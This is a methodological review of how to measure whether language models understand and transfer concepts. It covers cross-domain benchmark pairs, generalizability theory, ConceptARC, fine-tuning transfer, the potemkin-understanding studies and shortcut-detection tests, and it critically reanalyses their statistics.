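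- they come from different domains (physics, chemistry, biology or earth science);
- they have the same type of structure, such as recalling a formula and substituting values;
- each fact in *K*(*q*) corresponds to exactly one fact in *K*(*q*′), and exchanging them turns one solution into the other;
- *K*(*q*) and *K*(*q*′) have no fact in common.

In the first problem of one pair, the solver must find the pressure of 2.0 moles of gas at 300 K in 49.2 litres. The formula *PV* = *nRT* gives 1.0 atmosphere. In the second, the solver must find the pH of a weak acid with concentration *C* = 0.10 and dissociation constant *K*ₐ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The formula pH = −log √(*K*ₐ*C*) gives 2.87. In both cases the solver recalls a formula, substitutes the values and computes.

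These two problems use the same procedure but barely share a concept, so a model could understand gases and know nothing about acids. The arithmetic differs too, since only the acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm. Another pair comes closer to testing one concept in two domains. In one problem, a liquid flows at 18 m/s where a pipe is 2 cm wide, and the solver must find its speed where the pipe is 3 cm wide. In the other, a gas passes through a membrane whose cross-section grows from 4 to 6 cm². In both, the same amount must pass through every cross-section, so the flow is slower where the cross-section is larger. The pipe problem still takes an extra step, because the area of a pipe grows with the square of its width.

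The first problem in each of the 429 candidate pairs came from an existing science benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the second. Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3) then rated each pair from 1 to 5 on whether the logic matched, the knowledge was separate, the difficulty was equal and the problems were complete. A pair passed only if every judge rated it at least 3.5 on every criterion, which in whole numbers means 4 or 5. This left 217 pairs, and balancing the combinations of subjects reduced them to 144. The paper reports that leaving Claude off the panel would reject one of the 144, but this cannot happen under the stated rule, because removing a judge cannot make a passing pair fail.

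Two PhD-level annotators audited 50 candidate pairs, half of which the judges had accepted. The paper reports a precision of 94%, but only for the 42 pairs on which the annotators agreed. Its figures imply that all eight disagreements were over accepted pairs, which means both annotators approved 16 of the 25 accepted pairs, split on eight and rejected one.

At least one published pair of problems is faulty. The first problem is to find the probability that the average oxygen intake of 47 people falls within a certain range, and the answer is 0.6247. The second is to find the same kind of probability for the average concentration of 36 salt solutions. Its listed answer is also 0.6247, but the correct answer is about 0.88, so a correct solution would be marked wrong. Both problems also depend on the same statistical theorem, so the pair changes the setting without testing separate knowledge.

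### Whether one-sided gains show missing knowledge

Abdaljalil and colleagues compared a reasoning configuration with a standard one in five cases. Two of these switched reasoning on and off in the same model, and three compared different models. A *gain* is a problem that the reasoning configuration gets right and the standard one gets wrong. Their measure, *p*_know, is the share of pairs with any gain in which only one member gained:

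*p*_know = (pairs with a gain on one member) / (pairs with a gain on either or both).

Of 69 such pairs, 63 improved on only one member, so *p*_know is 91.3%. The paper argues that better reasoning should help on both members, because both require the same procedure, and concludes that reasoning modes mainly help models retrieve facts.

But gains were rare, so two would seldom fall on the same pair by chance. The 69 pairs contain 75 gains, out of 1,440 comparisons of single problems. If gains on the two members of a pair were independent, the expected number of joint gains in each case would be the number of gains on first members times the number on second members, divided by 144.

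| Comparison | Gains, first member | Gains, second member | Joint gains expected | Joint gains seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 11 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | 14 | 7 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on and off | 7 | 1 | under 0.1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B, Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 7 | 0.7 | 4 |
| All | 47 | 28 | 1.9 | 6 |

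Chance alone would produce about two joint gains, which would make *p*_know about 97%. Six occurred, and chance would produce six or more less than 2% of the time. The paper describes QwQ-32B's 77.8% as well above chance, but it is well below the 97% expected by chance. If anything, this is weak evidence that some improvements did carry over from one science to another.

That hint is weak because it depends on four pairs in the comparison of QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B. Some of the gains may also come from missing answers. Qwen3-32B gave no valid answer to 88 of the 288 problems with reasoning and 86 without, often because it ran out of space. These evidently count as wrong in the main results, since the model's accuracy rises from 37% to 54% when they are excluded. An apparent gain may therefore simply mean that one reply was cut off and the other was not. When the researchers excluded such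 problems from the first three comparisons, two joint gains remained, and about one would be expected by chance. They don't report this check for the other two comparisons.

The measure also counts a gain as one-sided when GPT-4o-mini had already solved one member of the pair, which made a joint gain impossible. GPT-4o-mini got 61.5% of the problems right. If its errors were independent, it would have failed both members of about 15% of pairs and exactly one member of about 47%. A reasoning model that solved every problem would then have a *p*_know of 76%, despite its perfect score in both subjects. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that improved reasoning may show only on the harder member.

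Not all the gains reflect an improvement, either. Switching on reasoning gave Qwen3-32B 21 gains and 20 losses, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 8 gains and 9 losses. Each configuration answered each problem only once, so many of these changes could be due to chance. A fairer test would run each configuration several times and use only pairs in which the standard configuration fails both members. If the reasoning configuration solves one member more often when it has solved the other than it does across these pairs overall, the improvement carries over.

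### Crossing concepts with domains

A tester can check whether one model's concept transfers by asking about at least two concepts in at least two domains. Suppose the second concept is the base rate, the rule that you can't judge evidence without knowing how common the thing in question is to begin with. The table shows the share of questions that two invented models answer correctly.

| Model | Concept | Business | Medicine | Drop |
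|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sunk cost | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| First | Base rates | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second | Sunk cost | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second | Base rates | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

Both models score lower on sunk cost in medicine than in business, and by the same amount. The first model's score on base rates drops just as much, so medicine is the harder domain for that model. The second model averages 0.7 in each domain, so neither is harder for it overall. It handles sunk cost better in business and base rates better in medicine, which suggests that its grasp of each concept is tied to a domain.

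The difference between the two drops is the *interaction*. It is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for the first model and 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6 for the second. The interaction, unlike a drop on its own, signals that a particular concept has failed to transfer.

An interaction of zero does not prove transfer, because the first model might have failed to apply either concept in medicine. A third row of questions that require the same reading and facts but neither concept would help to show whether this happened. If accuracy on those questions also falls by 0.3, the domain is harder, but if it stays level, the model probably has trouble with both concepts in medicine.

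Small interactions also depend on the scale. The first model's drops are equal in percentage points but not in log odds, where the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is 1.8 and the fall from 0.8 to 0.5 is 1.4. The second model's result holds on either scale because its two concepts rank the domains in opposite orders.

A third problem is that every cell of the table contains different questions. The medical questions about sunk cost, for example, may just be badly written or unusually hard. Giving the same questions to other models helps check for this. The questions are the likely cause if all the models show the same pattern, whereas a pattern found in only one model is evidence about that model.

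### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory*, which comes from educational testing, extends this comparison to many models, concepts and domains. It uses the same kind of variance decomposition as PVAP to estimate how much a score would change if the tester drew new questions, judges or domains. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applies it to tests in which one language model grades another's answers. Part of the variance in scores arises because some judges consistently give certain systems higher scores. Adding questions does not reduce this part, because each judge's bias is the same on every question.

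Domains can have the same effect. Suppose several models answer sunk cost questions in *n*_d domains, with *n*_i questions in each. By analogy with Anand's formula, the reliability of their average scores is

*G* = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_md/*n*_d + σ²_mi/(*n*_d*n*_i)).

Here σ²_m is the variance between the models' overall scores on the concept, σ²_md is the variance that arises because some models do better in some domains, and σ²_mi is the variance from individual questions and chance. *G* runs from 0 to 1. If σ²_m and σ²_md are equal, *G* cannot exceed 0.5 for a test in one domain, even with unlimited questions. With four domains, the limit rises to 0.8. A tester who asks a thousand business questions therefore learns less about a model's general grasp of sunk cost than the number of questions suggests.

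Anand found such a limit on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, where no number of questions could raise *G* above 0.60 with a single judge. That figure treats the judge as drawn from a panel of nine. With the judge drawn from six current judges, the limit was 0.80, so the result depends on which judges the tester considers eligible. It would also depend on the choice of domains. A set that includes quantum chemistry will make concepts look more tied to their subject than one that includes only kinds of business.

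To study transfer across several concepts, the tester needs each model's profile, meaning which concepts it handles better or worse than other models do. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a ratio that fits this purpose. The study examines whether a model ranks outcomes in the same way under different measuring instruments. With concepts in place of outcomes and domains in place of instruments, the ratio becomes

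dependence on domain = σ²_mcd / (σ²_mcd + σ²_mc).

The term σ²_mc measures how much the models' profiles differ when averaged over domains, and σ²_mcd measures how much those profiles change from one domain to another. A ratio near 0 means that a model has the same strengths and weaknesses in every domain, while a ratio near 1 means that a score on a concept applies only to the domain tested. Each combination of concept and domain needs several questions, or differences between single questions will look like effects of the domain.

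*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* states that variants can be treated as interchangeable only if they all measure the same thing. The calculation assumes this but cannot test it, so an expert has to judge from the content of the medical and business questions whether they measure the same thing before anyone calculates a variance.

Studies of language models have so far applied the theory to related questions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models of February 2026 on four safety benchmarks and found a *G* of 0.25 for a combined score, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. With so few models and benchmarks, almost any value is possible. The benchmarks also measure different properties, such as social bias and flattery of the user, so even a precise, low estimate of *G* would not show that one concept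 fails to transfer.

Gringras did find an interaction like the second invented model's. When a program split each flattery question into parts, had the model answer them separately and then combined the results, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Averaging the two changes would show almost no effect.

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) reports that models that do well in one MMLU subject generally do well in others, although the subjects differ in difficulty. But each subject tests its own concepts, so good scores in both marketing and physics do not show that a model has applied the same concept in both.

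### One rule on new inputs

The largest recent test organised by concept uses picture puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) extended ConceptARC, the successor to Odouard and Mitchell's hand-written puzzles. They describe the original ConceptARC as having ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, with three test inputs per task. Their ConceptARC-100 has 100 tasks per concept, or 1,600 in all. Each task shows three examples of a coloured grid before and after a change. The model has to infer the rule and apply it to ten new grids, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

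A program builds each task from a layout, a selector and an action. The layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red markers around it. Combining a selector for objects inside the rectangle with an action that colours them green gives a task for the concept "inside and outside". Replacing that selector with one for objects above a reference point gives a task for "above and below". The researchers reviewed every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% with inconsistent or ambiguous rules. An independent annotator named the intended concept for 96.75% of the tasks.

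The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the three best models solved.

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 83.3 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
| Top and bottom (2D) | 66.2 | 73.6 | 35.6 |
| Inside and outside | 58.0 | 61.3 | 33.8 |
| Same and different | 36.3 | 44.1 | 17.7 |
| Counting | 33.3 | 27.5 | 16.9 |
| Average of all 16 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 45.4 |

Gemma and GPT-OSS are level on "centre" but 38 points apart on "top and bottom". However, a low score on a concept may reflect how the puzzles present it. Mondorf and colleagues note that the new counting tasks show the count as stripes laid over the grid, which may be harder to produce than the separate bars in the original set.

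Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test inputs on 93% of tasks, but all ten on only 23%. If it had the same 63.5% chance on every input, it would solve all ten about 1% of the time. If it either grasped a rule completely or not at all, both figures would be about 63%. The actual figures fall between these two cases, so the model often solves some inputs of a task and fails others that follow the same rule.

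A model can infer the right rule and still fail to get all ten grids right. If it makes a mistake on one grid in ten on average, it will get all ten right only 35% of the time. Three examples may also be too few to learn from. VARC, a small model that the researchers trained from scratch on these tasks, fully solved 2% of them with three examples each and 58.3% with 24.

These tasks test whether a model applies one rule to new inputs of the same kind. They do not test transfer between subjects, because every task uses coloured grids and none needs outside facts. The task records list the layout, selector and action, so a tester could compare one concept across layouts as a modest domain shift. Mondorf and colleagues ran only open-weight models, so the scores do not describe the strongest proprietary models of late 2026.

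### What carries over after training

Another way to study transfer is to train a model on one kind of problem and test it on another. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, crossed two topics with two solution approaches to make four groups of 500 problems. The topics were probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements). One approach is to look for a quantity that stays the same while other things change, and the other is to count the same collection in two ways.

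The researchers trained five small base models on 450 worked solutions from one group at a time. They tested each model on a group that shared either the approach or the topic with its training data, but not both. Each group took a turn as the target and served once as the same-approach source and once as the same-topic source. A group with unusually good solutions therefore could not by itself create the average difference between the two kinds of source.

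Models solved more of the target problems after training on the same approach in a different topic than after training on the same topic with a different approach. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points, and it was 14.3 points on a second set of 800 problems with two other topics and two other approaches. Same-approach training gave better results for every model on every target group, 40 comparisons in all. For example, Llama 3 8B solved 0.8% of the combinatorics problems about unchanging quantities before training. It solved 25.7% after training on the same approach in probability, but only 6.4% after training on combinatorics problems with the other approach. Similar wording can't easily explain this, because by two measures the same-topic problems resembled the target problems more than the same-approach problems did.

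The size of the effect varied with the approach. In the second set, the advantage averaged about 25 points when the target problems used the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more objects than boxes, some box must hold at least two. It was about 4 points when the targets required counting the opposite of what the question asks. Goudarzi and colleagues caution that the quality of the training problems may explain such differences between targets. They also scored only final answers, so a model could have learned a recipe that works for many pigeonhole problems without learning the principle.

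The study measures what small models learn from further training, not whether a finished model applies what it already knows in a new subject. To test a finished model, a tester could put worked examples in the prompt. Before a medical question about sunk costs, the prompt would include either a solved sunk cost case from business or a solved medical question about another concept. Goudarzi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Didolkar and colleagues (2024) in which examples matched by mathematical skill helped more than examples matched by topic. If the business case helps with the medical question and the medical example does not, the model can use the concept across domains when the prompt includes an example of it, even if it fails to do so without one.

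## Comparing a model's definition of a concept with its use

A model may define the sunk cost fallacy correctly yet be able to apply it to medicine only after seeing a worked example. Examiners expect a student who defines the fallacy well to recognise cases of it too. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether a model's definition justifies the same expectation.

### Why a few questions can be enough for people

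The argument starts with all the texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function that marks each text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Nobody can check a person's interpretation against *f*\* on every text, because there are too many texts.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner therefore needs only enough questions to rule out the misunderstandings people actually have. A minimal set of questions that does this is a *keystone*.

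This constructed table shows how four interpretations of the sunk cost fallacy might handle four texts. A tick means the interpretation gets the text right.

| Interpretation | Definition | Budget case | Patient's case | Sound decision to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Person who thinks it concerns only money | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Person who thinks going on is always the fallacy | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
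| Language model | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |

Neither mistaken person gets the definition right, so the definition alone is a keystone. The patient's case and the sound decision together form another, because each mistaken person gets one of them wrong. The model passes the first keystone by defining the concept correctly but then misapplies the concept, so it has *potemkin understanding*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them. Each text such a model gets wrong is a *potemkin*.

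A set of keystone questions is a valid test for a model if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways as people. The test is also valid if the model makes mistakes that no person makes, as long as every such mistake also shows up in its answers to the keystone questions. But a tester who gives a model a school exam usually has no evidence that even this weaker condition holds. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another random sample from the same exam, but it may still fail at other tasks that use the same concepts.

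Mancoridis and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to supply the last word of the third line in a poem whose first line ended in "out", it then answered "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

### Defining 32 concepts and using them

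The main experiment tested seven models on 32 concepts, made up of 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic decisions) and 11 psychological biases. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL 72B, all much older than the frontier models of late 2026. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions to be correct.

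The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- *Classifying.* The model decided whether a text was an example of the concept. Each literary and game theory concept had five true and five false examples. For the biases, the model judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists.
- *Generating.* The model wrote an example under constraints, such as a haiku about gratitude that includes a given word.
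- *Editing.* The model changed a text so that it became an example of the concept or stopped being one, for instance by filling a gap in a poem.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying so that 1 equals chance, because a model that guesses gets half of those questions right. The 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong. They did not double the other two rates, so 0.40 means that 40% were wrong. One version of the paper gives 0.44 for classifying, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.

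*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, says that doubling makes the numbers look bigger and harder to interpret. The post halves all three rates to undo this, but the rates for generating and editing were never doubled, so halving them makes the models' failures on those tasks look half as common as they were. Gemini's rate for generating game theory examples was 1.00 because it got all nine wrong, but the halved rate implies that it got only half of them wrong.

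The next table gives plain error rates by subject, averaged over the seven models.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising game theory concepts and worst at writing examples of them, while the reverse was true for the biases. If errors came mainly from a weak grasp of the concepts, a subject that was hard in one task would probably be hard in the others too. The pattern suggests that many errors came from the tasks themselves.

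The game theory examples had to meet demanding constraints. For example, one player's best strategy might have to be choosing the first action with a given probability, or no number could appear twice. A model might fail such a task because of poor arithmetic. The printed constraint for symmetric games, that no number may appear twice across both players' payoffs, cannot be met. In a symmetric game, players who swap strategies also swap payoffs, so each player's payoffs also appear among the other's. The program that graded the games may have applied the constraint more loosely, and the problem affects only one of the 32 concepts. The literary tasks also had extra rules, such as avoiding all adjectives, so a valid haiku with one adjective could count as a failure to use the concept.

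Editing has a similar problem. Games made up 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall rate of 0.40 mostly describes game theory.

The measured error rate for classifying biases depends on how reliable the psychologists' labels are. If each of three psychologists independently judges 80% of the posts correctly, their majority will be wrong on about 10% of the posts, and a model that is always right will seem to have a 10% error rate. If each psychologist is right on 70%, that rate rises to 22%. Claude made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of biases, but it disagreed with the psychologists' majority on 31% of the classifications. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest error rate of the seven models on games, at 9%, and tied for the highest on biases, at 41%. It may have a poor grasp of the biases, or the posts may not have clear right answers.

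### Whether people who can define a concept can use it

These errors are evidence of potemkins only if people do better on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues say that we trust someone who can clearly define a haiku to understand haikus, but they did not give the tasks to people. The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them. In the formal argument, a keystone has to rule out every human misunderstanding, so a definition is not a keystone if even one person can give it without being able to apply it.

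A human baseline would show how much of the models' error rate exceeds that of people who can also define the concepts. The tester would ask people to define the concepts, then give the same tasks to those who succeeded. If these people got 20% of the classifications wrong, only 7.5 percentage points of the models' 27.5% error rate would be above the human rate. The post's author guesses that people would do better than the models, but wishes the study had measured it.

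Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether the tasks were too hard, and responded with examples of mistakes that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make. In one, GPT-4o correctly said that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. It was then asked for a possible third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, where any length between 5 and 9 would work, and gave a wrong length. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate such mistakes, so the examples show that potemkins exist but not how common they are. The triangle rule is also not one of the 32 concepts.

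The framework also doesn't allow for occasional mistakes. It treats a model's interpretation of a concept as fixed, so it takes one wrong answer after a correct definition as proof that the interpretation is wrong. But people who understand a concept sometimes misread questions or miscount syllables too, and only repeated runs would show which of a model's errors are systematic.

Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether a single correct definition is too weak a test of understanding. They required models to define a concept correctly and answer up to four classification questions correctly. They then counted a model as understanding the concept only if it answered ten more classification questions correctly. Their score for understanding rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added, which they describe as a modest gain.

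Like strict accuracy, however, this standard allows no errors, so a score of 0.40 is compatible with about 91% accuracy on single questions if errors are independent. The analysis was also a simulation, since it called for 14 questions per concept (four for the keystone and ten for the test) and the literary and game theory concepts had only ten classification questions each. But if the simulation is roughly right, a tester learns much more from a few correct uses of a concept than from a definition, and a keystone for models should include such uses.

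The study provides little evidence about whether a correct definition predicts better use. Testing this would require comparing concepts the models defined correctly with concepts they defined wrongly, and only 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong.

### Letting a model judge its own work

Hand-labelled answers are expensive, so Mancoridis and colleagues also developed two automatic procedures in which each model grades its own output. They added two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, for a total of nine models.

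The first procedure measures *incoherence*. The model writes five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts, then classifies each text as an example or a non-example in a separate conversation. If it writes "time and mine" as an example of a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) and later classifies it as a non-example, its answers are inconsistent. The average score was 0.22, which is again double the actual rate, so the models' answers were inconsistent about 11% of the time.

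The second procedure starts with a question from MMLU that the model has answered correctly. The model writes five more questions that test the same concept and answers each one. It also rewrites each answer to include a subtle error. It then grades the original and altered answers without being told which is which. It should accept the originals and reject the altered ones, and any other grade counts as a potemkin. On average, about 31% of the grades were potemkins, which corresponds to a score of 0.62.

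The table converts both scores to plain disagreement rates, rounded to the nearest half per cent.

| Model | Contradicts its own examples | Unexpected grade for its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 6.5% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
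| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |

The two columns correlate at about −0.5. With only nine models, that may be chance, but there is no sign that the two procedures rank the models similarly, as they should if both measured how well a model grasps concepts. For example, o3-mini is almost perfectly coherent by the first measure but misjudges a third of its own answers by the second.

The difference probably comes from what the models have to judge. In the first procedure, a model can choose short, obvious examples, which it then has to recognise. In the second, it has to find a small mistake in a longer answer, and a model may understand a concept well but still miss such mistakes. A model that accepted every answer would misgrade all the altered ones, which are half of the total, and the rates for Gemini, Llama and Qwen are not far below half. The published score combines the original and altered answers,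 so it doesn't show whether these models accepted too many.

A low incoherence score is weak evidence of understanding, because a model can be consistently wrong. Llama had an incoherence score of zero on the psychological biases, yet it disagreed with the psychologists on 31% of the posts.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the second score as a lower bound on the true potemkin rate. They reason that when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and either error shows a misunderstanding. When the model accepts a wrong answer, the procedure misses the error, so the true rate can only be higher.

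Their illustration shows the difficulty with this argument. Claude wrote a question about two people, one whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It answered that they are third cousins, then graded this correct answer as wrong. The grandfathers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and the two people are third cousins. When grading, Claude may have misunderstood what a third cousin is, or it may have lost count of the generations. The procedure counts either error as a misunderstanding of the concept.

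Other disagreements may have nothing to do with the concept. If the model wrote an ambiguous question, it may interpret the question one way when answering and another way when grading. The grading prompt also requires all the reasoning to be correct, so an arithmetic slip leads the model to reject an otherwise sound answer.

The altered answers can also make the score too high to be a lower bound. If a model tries to add an error but leaves the answer correct, a good grader will accept it, and the procedure will count a potemkin. Suppose a model answers and grades everything correctly but fails to add a real error in 20% of its attempts. It will have unexpected grades on 10% of all answers and a published score of 0.20.

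The plain rate of 31% is therefore a lower bound on how often something goes wrong in writing, answering, altering or grading, but a model may misunderstand concepts less often than that. Doubling the rate to 0.62 changes the scale without revealing any more errors, so the doubled score is not a lower bound. People could check a sample of the disagreements, without seeing the model's grade, to find how many were really about the concept.

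### Whether newer models agree with themselves

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) applied a similar method to ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They took questions from five benchmarks and asked each model to name the concept each question relied on, which produced 491 concepts. For multiple-choice questions, the model also had to answer the original question correctly, much as it had to pass a keystone in the earlier study.

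Each model then took 12 kinds of test. In most of them, it wrote something with a required property, then judged in response to a separate prompt whether the text had it. The table shows how often the ten models agreed with themselves on six of the tests.

| What the model had to write | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A valid example of the concept | 94% |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 90% |
| An invalid example of the concept | 83% |
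| A list of valid examples | 80% |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | 79% |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | 46% |

The tests of valid and invalid examples resemble the earlier incoherence test. Average disagreement across the two tests is about 11.5%, compared with 11% in 2025, so it isn't clear that the newer models contradicted themselves less. The comparison is rough because the concepts differ and the 2026 prompts ask for non-textbook examples, which may be harder to judge.

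Some low scores are probably due to the test's format. Mistral Large confirmed only 28% of its own invalid examples. The question was whether the text was "an invalid example" of the concept, and a model might answer "no" because it classifies the text as not an example at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 confirmed only 26% of its lists of valid examples. One doubtful entry is enough to fail a list, so longer lists are more likely to fail.

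High scores can be misleading too. In ten of the 12 tests, all but the two that alter multiple-choice questions, the consistent answer is "yes", so a model that always says "yes" would score 100% without understanding any of the concepts. The 2025 incoherence test avoids this by asking the same question about examples and non-examples, so such a model would be right only half the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that further work needs to separate consistency from a tendency to say "yes".

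They also investigated whether models that agree with themselves make fewer mistakes in medicine. They used a collection of 215 mistakes from conversations between AI doctors and patients, which clinicians had confirmed as real errors. In one, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness, and the model discussed anxiety at length before it mentioned when to seek emergency care. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, they calculated three quantities:

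- *Y*, the share of the known mistakes related to the concept that the model repeated;
- *A*, the model's accuracy on ordinary exam questions about the concept, which averaged 90%;
- *C*, its agreement with itself over the 12 tests, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

They then fitted the equation

log odds of *Y* = β₀ + β₁*A* + β₂*C*.

The estimate of β₂ was +1.116 (*p* = 0.036), so the more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after accounting for their exam accuracy. If self-agreement protected against mistakes, β₂ would be negative. For example, if one model repeats 30% of the mistakes, the equation predicts that another with the same exam accuracy, but with *C* higher by 0.3, would repeat about 37%.

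This result comes from only nine models, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview became unavailable during the study. It also depends heavily on the test of incomplete reasoning, in which a model has to give a right answer, leave out a necessary step in the reasoning, and later recognise that something is missing. Without that test, β₂ falls to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.24). Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that many of the medical mistakes are also omissions, such as a missing warning to seek urgent care.

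That similarity alone does not explain why the models with more agreement made more mistakes, since recognising an omission ought to help. One possible explanation is that thorough models, when asked for incomplete reasoning, may give a complete explanation anyway and later answer, correctly, that nothing is missing. This would count as inconsistency on the test, although the same thoroughness would help them avoid omissions with patients. People could check this by reading the explanations to see which were incomplete.

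Self-agreement also did not predict which concepts a particular model was likely to get wrong. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within each model, β₂ fell to 0.147 (*p* = 0.66). For instance, a model that consistently recognised its own examples of seizures was not measurably more or less likely to repeat known mistakes about seizures than about concepts on which it contradicted itself.

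## Checking whether right answers come from the intended concept

A model can have both high accuracy and high consistency if it uses a shortcut that gives the same answer as the concept on every test item. If the shortcut depends on the facts of a problem, rewording won't expose it, because a good rephrasing keeps the facts.

In a sunk cost question, a model might compare expected sales with the total cost instead of the remaining cost. That is a form of the fallacy, but it often leads to the right decision.

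| Already spent | Still to spend | Sales | Decision by the concept | Decision by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $3 million | $2 million | Stop | Stop |
| $1 million | $3 million | $6 million | Go on | Go on |
| $8 million | $3 million | $5 million | Go on | Stop |

If a test has only items like those in the top two rows, a model can't pass by always saying "stop", but it can score 100% for both accuracy and consistency by using the total cost instead of the remaining cost. The two rules give different answers only when sales fall between the two costs, as in the bottom row. A tester can write more items of that kind, or ask the model for its rule and check whether it matches the answer.

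### Items on which the shortcut fails

The tester starts by listing shortcut rules that would pass the existing test, such as common misconceptions and patterns in the items themselves. For each shortcut, the tester writes items on which it gives a different answer from the concept. The test also needs comparison items that require the same reading and arithmetic but on which the shortcut and the concept give the same answer. A model that passes the comparison items and fails the others is probably using the shortcut.

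Asking for an amount helps because a plain "no" could come from many mistakes. In the bottom row, applying the concept gives a gain of $2 million from now on, while the shortcut gives a loss of $6 million.

Another method is to remove the feature that a shortcut relies on while keeping the concept intact. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC and unrelated to the ARC science questions. The usual text version represents each colour by a digit from 0 to 9. The digits are arbitrary, so any rule that uses their order or whether they are even is a shortcut.

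When the researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They suggest that training on such puzzles has made the model depend on the digits. But grids of punctuation marks may also be harder for a model to read. Reassigning the ten digits to different colours would be a cleaner test, because it would disrupt any rule based on the digits' order without changing the format.

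*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) added irrelevant clauses to school word problems, and Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) gave models familiar tasks under unfamiliar conventions, such as arithmetic in base 9. *CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to turn existing mathematics problems into nine kinds of test. In one problem, Ali has $21 and Leila gives him half of her $100. One version adds that Ali had already counted his money twice, and another says that "half" means one-third. A geometry problem might redefine the area of a triangle as four times the sum of its sides.

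The table gives the percentage of problems that three models passed in some of these versions. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Model | Problems | Original | Irrelevant clause | New numbers | Redefined term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.4 | 94.6 | 92.1 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4 | MATH | 75.8 | 73.2 | 63.2 | 61.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 83.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 | 58.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | MATH | 48.2 | 48.6 | 45.7 | 37.9 |
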